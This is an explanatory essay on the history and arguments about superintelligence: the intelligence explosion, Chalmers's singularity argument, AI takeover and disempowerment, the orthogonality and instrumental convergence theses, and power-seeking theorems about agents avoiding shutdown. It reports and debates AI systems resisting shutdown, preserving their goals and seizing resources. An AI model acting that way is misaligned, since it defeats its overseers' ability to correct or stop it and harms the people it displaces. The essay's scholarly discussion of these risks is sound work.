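# Whether superhuman intelligence would be the decisive event for humanity, and how a superintelligence would treat lesser minds

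## What the question is and where it came from

A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including planning, research and persuasion. Nobody has built one, but some of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies are trying to. Writers were arguing about the consequences well before the first electronic computer.

The argument is about two questions. The first is whether the arrival of superhuman intelligence would be the decisive event for humanity, meaning the event whose outcome settles most of what happens to people afterwards, for better or worse. The second is how a superintelligence would treat lesser minds, meaning minds much less capable than the one that holds power over them. Humans would be lesser minds compared with a superintelligence, as animals are compared with humans.

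Whether superhuman intelligence would be the decisive event for humanity and how a superintelligence would treat lesser minds are independent questions. The English writer Samuel Butler answered yes to the first and expected machines to treat people kindly. In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, he predicted that machines would take over "the supremacy of the earth" and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He wrote that people treat their horses and dogs well on the whole, and that machines would treat people well too because they would need people to feed and mend them.

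The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman takes nearly the opposite view. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) doubts that AI can keep improving itself without human help, and he calls predictions that it will soon kill everyone irresponsible. In his view, empathy, altruism and moral sense do not appear to reduce to algorithms. He does not expect a superhuman machine soon and never says how one would behave, but his premises imply that it would lack empathy.

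A practical reason to keep the questions apart is that many people, according to Nielsen (2025), wrongly dismiss the whole risk of artificial superintelligence because they find a rogue machine implausible. His *ASI existential risk* argues that the basic danger is the raw power superintelligence would confer, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. That danger doesn't depend on a machine escaping control, so a superintelligence that did exactly what its owners told it to do could still decide humanity's future.

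### The terms

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the word to a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, plays those games far better than its engineers but is nowhere near a superintelligence, because it can do almost nothing else. The definition doesn't specify whether a superintelligence would have consciousness, feelings or goals, or what its goals would be.

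Bostrom also supplied the usual definition of an existential risk. In *Existential Risk* he defines it as a risk that "Earth-originating intelligent life" will go extinct prematurely, or that something will drastically and permanently destroy what that life could have become. An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk is realized, and humanity either dies out or survives with most of its potential permanently lost. The definition specifies "premature" extinction because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe.

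However, "Earth-originating intelligent life" would include thinking machines from Earth. If humans died out and machines with worthwhile lives carried on, someone could conclude from Bostrom's wording that no existential catastrophe had happened. The view that such a replacement could be a good outcome is called successionism. In a debate about how humans would fare, it is safer to use the narrower sense, which counts human extinction as a catastrophe whatever comes after it.

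In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt defines misaligned AIs as AIs that end up egregiously going against their developer's intentions and that no other human group controls. An AI takeover happens when such AIs seize effectively all power. He excludes cases in which AIs pay or trade for that power and then largely keep their side of the deal.

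An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Greenblatt thinks it would strip all humans of power but is unlikely to drive them extinct. According to *More Was Possible*, a 2025 book review in Asterisk, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but agree much less about whether human extinction would follow.

Humans who survived a takeover would be disempowered, meaning they would live on without control over their future. Disempowerment can also happen without any seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" after a long series of small steps. According to the paper, large social systems mostly give people what they want today, and even the bad systems of the past relied on humans, who therefore kept some influence over them. As AI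 develops, these systems could drift away from human wishes, and drift in one could worsen drift in others. Humanity could then lose control of its future without any single decisive event.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a test for when disempowerment is permanent. Humans must have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. Handing tasks to machines does not meet the test as long as people can still change the objectives and the rules. But disempowerment could be permanent even if people were numerous and prosperous and human officials were still formally in charge.

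### The history of the idea

Butler wrote his letter four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, and it reads partly as a joke. He treats machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to people as animals are shaped by natural selection. The letter's lasting idea is that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Butler argues that machines would treat people kindly because they could not reproduce without human help, though he admits that this might change one day. He predicts that machines will keep people in comfort, as people keep domestic animals, but he ends by demanding the destruction of every machine. If he meant any of it seriously, the prospect of good treatment evidently did not reconcile him to being domesticated.

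Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, took up the thought when the first electronic computers were running. Turing (1951), *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, was a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He gave two reasons why machines would soon outstrip people once they could think: they would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, we should "expect the machines to take control", but he did not say what they would do with it. He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had reworked his letter.

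I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century, which was wrong, and would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was a good guess. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

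The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the event its popular name, the "technological singularity". He first used the term on a panel in 1982, according to his own account in the SF Dictionary's entry *Singularity*, and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He wrote there that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, the world will "pass far beyond our understanding". The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" earlier, in a conversation that his colleague Stanisław Ulam recorded, but he was referring to ever-faster technical progress in general, while Vinge was referring specifically to the creation of something smarter than a human.

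Ten years later, Vinge (1993) set the idea out at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed for several routes to it, including computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind that speed alone does not produce. He suggested that a thousand years of dog thoughts might not add up to a single human insight.

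Vinge made the second question vivid. He objected that people could not expect to use Good's machine as a tool, since rabbits and chimpanzees don't get to use humans that way. He thought extinction was possible but perhaps not the scariest outcome, and asked his audience to think of the different ways people relate to animals. He then recalled Good's proposal of a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge found the rule wonderful and paradoxical, but had trouble saying what anyone would gain by following it, and most of his friends did not believe in it. His remarks are an early statement of a still-unresolved dispute over whether a powerful mind could have a reason to be kind to a weak one.

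*Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), published between Vinge's two texts, gave a much more cheerful account of human replacement. Moravec, a roboticist, foresaw robots that would carry on human culture, and their own design, without people. "Our DNA will find itself out of a job," he wrote. He described a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but insisted in the same passage that this was not oblivion. He saw the machines as humanity's children and heirs, rather than as the rival species in Butler's account, which keeps people as livestock. In another essay, *After Life*, he put the machines of the day at the mental level of insects and estimated the remaining gap by comparing the human retina with computer operations that do about the same job.

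Bostrom made the subject an academic one. In an early essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that superintelligence is "not just another technology" and deserves serious thought even from people who think it has only a small chance of coming soon. He also warned against imagining a superintelligence as a kind of person, which he thought led to many mistakes. That warning applies to Butler's contented machines as well as to vengeful ones. In his 2014 book, he argued that a superintelligence would be hard to control and could take over the world to achieve its goals, whatever they were. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book and judged it markedly more rigorous and comprehensive than anything before it.

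By 2023 the worry had spread well beyond philosophy. Hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as did the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the most capable systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long campaigned on the danger, went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They hold that sufficiently smart AIs would develop goals of their own, that these would conflict with human goals, and that humans would lose. Earlier writers had mostly discussed what might happen, but Yudkowsky and Soares state that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", every person on Earth will die, and they add that they do not mean this as hyperbole. Critics sometimes forget that the claim is conditional on present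 methods and present understanding.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026) reports that the length of certain software tasks that the leading systems complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Over the longer period since 2019, the doubling time was about seven months. AI has also helped solve famous open problems in mathematics. In September OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Klainerman mentions reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture bearing on how the prime numbers are distributed,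 and others have independently verified the proof. AI also does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, which has probably begun to speed up progress. None of these systems meets Bostrom's definition. Klainerman accepts that many of the new proofs are correct but denies that they show an ability to invent new concepts and theories, which he considers the creative core of human mathematics.

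### The positions

Most of the debate falls into five positions. The first, where Good and Vinge both started, is that superhuman intelligence would matter more than any other event. This claim is only about importance, so people who accept it can still disagree about everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares combine it with a second position, that a superintelligence would pursue its own aims at humanity's expense. Greenblatt and others hold a third, that even a misaligned superintelligence might well spare humans, because it cared about them a little or because trade or outside pressure made it worthwhile. A fourth, more hopeful group expects a wiser mind to have better values than ours. Some of them think it would look after people, and some, in the spirit of Moravec, would accept it as humanity's replacement. The fifth position is that of the sceptics, who reply that intelligence is not the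 same as power and that change will be slow. Williams sympathises with them but concedes that their best arguments are about the speed and scale of change and don't dispute its direction.

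## The case that superhuman intelligence would matter more than any other event

The argument that superhuman intelligence would matter more than anything else is mostly I. J. Good's. He published it in 1965, though *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to something he wrote in 1959. The intelligence explosion Good described depends on an ultraintelligent machine being able to design a machine better than itself. It could do so because people designed it, and it is better than people at designing machines. Its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

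Good also tried to put a price on the machine. One estimate put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at 100,000 million pounds or more. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times that, or one "megakeynes", but he added that "the sign is uncertain". He was fairly confident that the effect would be enormous, but much less confident that people would like it. He thought the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely but might also make humanity redundant.

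Good considered an objection from a science fiction story, that a machine might refuse to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

### Chalmers's version

Good's argument takes up one paragraph and leaves a lot unstated. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt it with explicit premises so that opponents could say which one they reject. Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, defines three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

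1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once human-level AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, or superintelligence, before too long, absent defeaters. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so it does not need a sudden leap. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial.

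He gives two arguments for premise 1. The brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so he can set aside whether the machine would be conscious. In 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but the premise is much easier to accept now.

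Whether premise 2 holds depends on how people build human-level AI. Some methods of making intelligence do not produce smarter results when people refine them. Chalmers remarks that better sex does not produce more intelligent babies, and simulating a brain more accurately would not make it much cleverer. But people can nearly always improve a computer program or a learning algorithm, so human-level AI built with machine learning would probably not stay at the human level for long.

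The argument depends most on premise 3, because the first two premises lead only to a machine somewhat better than the best human. Any further improvement comes from machines designing machines. Chalmers assumes that each generation can produce another that is better by a similar proportion. He calls this the proportionality thesis and says it is the most crucial assumption in the argument.

If every generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, the gain halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, and the total improvement levels off at about 21%.

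Chalmers thinks gains are more likely to grow than to shrink. His example is Turing, who was not so different from an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is decent evidence that small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design. It is weaker evidence for the proportionality thesis, which requires the gains to persist over many generations, because research problems may get harder as the easy ones run out. Thorstad (2022) criticizes the argument on this point in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calling its growth assumptions "scientifically implausible".

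Nobody knows what "10% more intelligent" means for a machine, and Chalmers concedes that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. He therefore offers a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. If a system that programs better can also create better programmers, and some other ability, such as scientific reasoning, rises along with programming ability, then both abilities would grow explosively unless something prevented it.

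Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are about motivation. Humans might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might decide that creating a successor was against its own interests, much like the machine in Good's story. A single AI+ that badly wanted to create greater minds might overcome this, but only if it came first, because other AI+ systems might be able to stop a later one.

### From intelligence to power

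Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only that superintelligence will exist. To think it would be the decisive event, one must also believe that greater intelligence would bring greater power over the world. Chalmers treats this as an open question. People care about an intelligence explosion because they care about particular abilities, such as doing science, waging war, making peace and taking over the world, and these might not all rise together. He suspects that enough of them would.

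The usual support for this step comes from human history. In the preface to his 2014 book, Bostrom observes that other animals are stronger than humans and have sharper claws, and that humans have only a modest advantage in general intelligence. That advantage gave people language, technology and complex societies, and it compounded as each generation built on the last. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Bostrom infers that the fate of humans would depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

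The comparison with gorillas shows that a gap in intelligence can become a gap in power. But human power came from very large numbers of people sharing and storing what they learned, rather than from individual cleverness. One person alone in a forest has little power over gorillas. Machines might be better than people at sharing and storing knowledge, because an extra copy of an artificial mind costs almost nothing apart from the hardware, as Bostrom noted in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. However, unlike gorillas, who had no say in what humans would be like, people will get to design at least the first of the machines.

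### Three meanings of "decisive"

People who say that superhuman intelligence would matter more than any other event can mean at least three different things:

- AI accounts for the largest single share of existential risk.
- AI will have the largest effect on the long-run future, whether good or bad.
- AI changes every other risk, because a superintelligence could end or worsen the danger from pandemics, war and climate change.

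The easiest claim to state, and probably the least useful, is that AI accounts for the largest share of existential risk. AI could rank first simply because all the other risks are small. The claim also ignores good outcomes. A superintelligence that was certain to be safe would add nothing to existential risk but could still transform the world. People disagree about the ranking, too. According to an old encyclopedia article on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, some of his colleagues thought nuclear war was a greater threat. The ranking also depends partly on how analysts classify risks. If terrorists used an AI system to design a virus that killed everyone, one analyst might count the deaths under AI and another under pandemics.

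**The largest effect on the long-run future.** This claim is closer to what Good meant by a huge value of uncertain sign. It requires the effects to be lasting as well as large. Extinction is permanent, but most other outcomes last only if something maintains them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests several ways this might happen. A dictator could copy loyal AI systems unchanged, whereas human supporters can change their minds. Countries could use AI to enforce a treaty that both sides later came to regret. Whoever first settled another star system might keep it indefinitely, because star systems appear easier to defend than to attack.

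Nobody has shown that any of these arrangements would hold for centuries. If one did, AI would have allowed people to fix the values of others living centuries later, which earlier transforming technologies such as the steam engine did not do.

**Superintelligence would change every other risk.** Of the three claims, this one has the most concrete support. Good expected that the machines might solve the problems created by "microbes and men". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would nearly eliminate the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, because it could deploy countermeasures. His earlier essay adds environmental destruction to the problems it could solve, and suggests that it could probably develop weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely.

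The same abilities could make things worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a state with effective missile defence could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals might strike before the defence was ready. Cheaper gene synthesis would make it easier to engineer a pandemic. In their extreme case for climate, fusion power grows until it produces half as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth, and the waste heat warms the planet by tens of degrees even without carbon emissions.

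This argument holds even if AI is not the largest risk and never harms anyone directly. It also makes comparisons between risks harder to interpret, since nobody can estimate the danger of pandemics over the next century without assuming something about AI.

### Which technology should come first

If superintelligence would change the other risks, it matters whether it arrives before or after other dangerous technologies. Bostrom made this argument about advanced nanotechnology in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He assumed that someone will eventually build superintelligence if it is possible, so humanity will have to face its risks either way. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, whereas a superintelligence that comes first and goes well can help people avoid the dangers of nanotechnology.

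Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology carries a 5% chance of existential catastrophe and superintelligence carries 20%, and that a safe superintelligence would eliminate the nanotechnology risk. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding both catastrophes. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 95% of 80%, or 76%. Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

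The argument for hurrying only works if superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra years allowed researchers to cut its risk from 20% to 15%, then letting nanotechnology come first would give a nearly 81% chance of avoiding both dangers, and waiting would be slightly better. So the argument depends on how dangerous the wait is and how much safety work researchers would do during it.

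By 2014 Bostrom was in less of a hurry. *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on his book, explains that he did not welcome fast progress in computer hardware, largely because he considered the risk of staying in the present situation low compared with the risk of the transition to AI. His book recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce existential risk. Brundage found this hard to disagree with but complained that Bostrom gave little idea of which technologies to speed up, or how.

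Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) applies the idea to AI itself, comparing several orders in which AI might change the world. The most dangerous is one in which AI has only modest effects until a sudden breakthrough leads to superintelligence, so that people face it with roughly today's institutions. It would be safer if AI tools that help people reason and coordinate came into wide use first, and Forethought suggests deliberately speeding up such tools.

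### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse try to estimate how much faster technology would advance once AI could do the work of human researchers. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. The computing power available for running AI has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year. These trends multiply, so AI research effort can grow about 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% a year for human research effort.

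While AI contributes only a small part of all research, its growth barely affects the total. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, the total starts to grow roughly as fast as AI's contribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this will probably happen within two decades.

They then use a standard economic model to estimate that a century of progress in ten years would require a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade. The increase is far more than tenfold because the model accounts for discoveries getting harder to find as knowledge accumulates and for researchers duplicating each other's work when they work in parallel.

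| | Growth per year | Total over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human researchers alone | 4% | about 1.5-fold |
| Needed for a century of progress | just under 2-fold | 600-fold |
| Needed after an allowance for slow experiments and scarce equipment | about 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort after matching humans, conservative scenario | 5-fold | about 10 million-fold |
| AI research effort after matching humans, aggressive scenario | 25-fold | about 100 trillion-fold |

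The conservative scenario leaves out any feedback loop in which AI improves its own software. MacAskill and Moorhouse give such a loop roughly even odds, but their conclusion does not depend on it. Someone can therefore reject the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers's argument relies on, and still expect a century of technological progress in a decade.

The weakest part of the argument is probably its allowance for experiments and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse simply assume that these raise the required effort about tenfold. If progress in medicine, for example, has to wait for trials that take years, a million extra researchers thinking about the results will not speed it up much. They reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance quickly even if medicine did not, and that with so much thinking available, people could design each experiment extremely well.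 That may be enough to keep the average rate of progress high, but progress would still be uneven, and its social effects would depend on which fields had advanced.

One thought experiment shows why speed matters by squeezing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Human thinking does not speed up, so it is as if people had to manage those hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

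MacAskill and Moorhouse oppose what they call the "all or nothing" view, on which humanity either fails to align AI and loses everything or succeeds and lets AI solve the rest. They consider AI takeover a serious danger, but one of many, including new weapons, people seizing power with AI's help, the moral status of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. An aligned superintelligence could help with many of these, but some will arrive before it does, and some solutions work only in advance. For example, the United States and China might agree today to share power regardless of who builds superintelligence first, since each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of everything. After one of them has won, the winner would no longer have a reason to make that agreement.

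### If the gap is small or opens slowly

The claims about the long-run future and about every other risk seem to depend on a superintelligence quickly becoming much more powerful than everyone else. A slightly superhuman machine among many others could not end war or pandemics by itself. Brundage reports two reasons to expect a more limited outcome like this. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that intelligence is a collection of many separate mental skills with no single place to improve it, so one project could not get far ahead of the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, suggested in 2015 that AI might run into a wall of complexity, which would leave computers about as smart as people but with quicker access to knowledge. This year's proofs of famous open problems are some evidence against a wall at the human level. They don't bear much on Hanson's point, because several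 companies have systems of similar strength.

The speed of the transition matters because a slower one gives people more time to correct mistakes. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow transition in which some people remain smarter than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches the level of an average person. During that time, people could work with the machines as equals, test and reprogram them, and build institutions for cooperation. They would have long expected superintelligence by the time it arrived.

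But a slow change can determine the future as thoroughly as a fast one if nobody can reverse it. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that Russia's territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of better military technology, and that the modern state is still powerful largely because of that land. They also worry about gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require a sudden leap in ability. Fifty years of warning would help only if countries used them, and a country that held back might fall behind one that did not. Chalmers also allows centuries for the first step in his argument and decades for the others.

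I think this reply works, but it makes superintelligence itself less special.

If the transition to superintelligence is slow, weaker AI will have decades to change who holds power and what people believe before any superintelligence exists. Forethought argues that these earlier changes will shape everything that comes later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people could use AI to seize control of a country before any AI could do it alone. Those people would then decide what the first superintelligence was for.

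## The case that a superintelligence would pursue its own aims at humanity's expense

The case that a superintelligence would act at humanity's expense is largely that people don't know how to make it want what they choose, and so can't decide what it is for. According to this argument, a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and resources, survival and freedom from interference would probably help it achieve whatever goal it had. Present training methods do not reliably produce the goals that developers intend. So a superintelligence would probably want something different from what people want, and would have a reason to take what they need and to stop them from interfering.

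In this argument, a machine "wants" something if it reliably picks actions that bring that thing about, so it doesn't have to be malicious or conscious.

### Intelligence does not settle goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the first step the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A brilliant machine could have as its only final goal counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill works equally well for any end.

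The thesis sounds strange partly because all the highly intelligent minds people know are human. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different, but their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An observer looking at their brains side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible. It does not imply that a superintelligence's goals would be bad, or drawn at random from all possible goals. Bostrom did think a simple goal like calculating pi would probably be easier to build in than human values, but that is less obvious now that the leading systems begin by learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

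The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) objected that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which covers every kind of thinking that people do. But the claim that intelligence can go with any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving whatever goal one already has. General intelligence includes the ability to reason about ethics, so a machine with enough of it to defeat humanity should also realise that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a superintelligent Go player could work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, but never that it is better to keep a promise than to break one.

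Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. The machine can think about ethics as well as anyone. But to decide whether to preserve ecosystems instead of making paperclips, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would nearly always mean fewer of them. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such an intelligent machine could not rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips.

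This answer is right about a pure paperclip maximiser, though partly by definition. It leaves open whether a real AI would have such a pure goal. Häggström doubts that humans have clear final goals, and he attributes their willingness to try new ones to confusion about what they want. An AI that learned from human writing might be confused in the same way. He also allows that there may be objective moral truths that would motivate any mind that understood them.

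Even a machine with a perfectly clear goal would sometimes choose to change it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, give the example of an AI that offers Alice a reward for being nice to it. Once she has been nice, giving her the reward would be a pure loss for the AI, so she expects it to cheat and is not nice in the first place. If the AI visibly rewrites its goals so that it hates breaking promises, Alice will trust it, and the AI does better even by its old goals. For this kind of reason, AIs in fierce competition with each other might all drift towards similar goals. But this should not reassure humans much, because an AI far more powerful than everyone around it does not need anyone's trust.

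*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, goes further and denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so the agent is not neglecting any goal it has. Even if that is correct, a machine deciding whether to change its goals would still have to judge the change by the goals it had before changing them.

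### Different goals, similar means

Many different goals call for the same means, so some of what a superintelligence would do may be predictable even if it could want almost anything. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008 with the example of a chess-playing robot. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes his prediction that "without special precautions, it will resist being turned off", and that it will also copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program the robot to do these things, because they all help it win at chess.

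Bostrom calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis, and lists five things that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists later can keep working towards its goal.
- **Keeping its goals unchanged.** If someone gives a paperclip maximiser a new goal, it will make fewer paperclips.
- **Greater intelligence.** Better thinking leads to better decisions.
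- **Better technology.** It lets the agent get more of what it wants from the same materials.
- **Resources.** Almost any project can use more matter, energy and computing power.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit how many resources a machine would seek. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again to be sure, then build better instruments and check once more. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the machine has nothing better to do and using resources has no downside for it, it has no reason to stop.

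Humans might threaten the machine's plans, and their bodies and surroundings are resources it could use. Bostrom accepts that the machine might treat people well while that was the best way to get what it wanted. But if it came to expect more digits of pi from a world without humans, its behaviour would change at once. People could learn little about how it would act once powerful from seeing it behave well while it was weak. Bostrom adds, however, that the reasons to expand without limit are clearest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and that nobody fully understands how they change when there are other powerful agents.

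The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that people who worry about this confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. He argues that humans compete for dominance because natural selection favoured ancestors who did, and that there is no reason for an engineered machine to have the same urge. Bostrom agrees that people should not assume machines have human drives. He even dislikes Omohundro's use of the word "drive", since people fill out tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do it. A machine could likewise seek control for practical reasons, without any desire to dominate.

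So Pinker's objection works against the power-hungry robots of films but not against instrumental convergence. And if the urge to dominate comes from evolution, so do affection and fairness, and engineers would have to put those into a machine too. An AI that learns from human writing, though, might pick up some of all three.

### The power-seeking theorem

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) turned part of this reasoning into mathematics. In a toy example, an agent chooses between two doors. Door A leads to three rooms, and door B leads to one. The agent picks a door, then a room behind it, and stays there forever. Each room's reward is drawn independently at random from the same distribution, and the agent knows all four rewards before it chooses.

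Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, so the best room is behind door A with probability 3/4. The agent will choose door A three times out of four because it leaves more options open, although the rooms behind it are no better on average than the room behind door B.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If the rewards in the toy case are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of the three rooms behind door A is worth 0.75 on average, while the single room behind door B is worth 0.5. Door A therefore gives the agent more power.

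The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn independently at random. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, and the highest reward ends up behind A in 18 of them and behind B in 6. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that one action is best under at least as many assignments as another if the futures the first opens up include a copy of all the futures the second opens up, and neither set can be reached any other way.

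The same reasoning applies to AI if the room behind door B is a state in which the agent is off. An agent that is off stays off, so shutdown leads to only one end state, while an agent that keeps running may be able to reach many. If it could reach 99, the best of the hundred would require it to stay on in 99% of cases. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would usually avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

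But developers do not choose goals by shuffling rewards. If they successfully train the agent to prefer the room behind door B, it will go through door B every time, and the 18 assignments that favour door A will not affect what it does. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) calls this problem designer neutrality. People want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and a theorem that leaves out those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment.

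Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) tried to narrow the gap between random and trained goals. As Clark reports, they assumed that an agent learns some goal that fits its training, and argued that it would then probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is mathematical, not experimental. The argument matters because many different goals can fit the same training, but its conclusion still depends on which of those goals real training tends to produce.

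### How strong is the incentive?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that a superintelligence's desires would be random but still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he won't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an AI that wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to accumulate resources first, because that would delay the milk.

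Gallow then imagines an AI called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, including desires about her own actions. Given any two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more options, she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. When she has to plan several steps ahead, she is also biased towards keeping her desires as they are and leaving herself more choices for later. These biases can be small. In one example, her chances of picking each of three options are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

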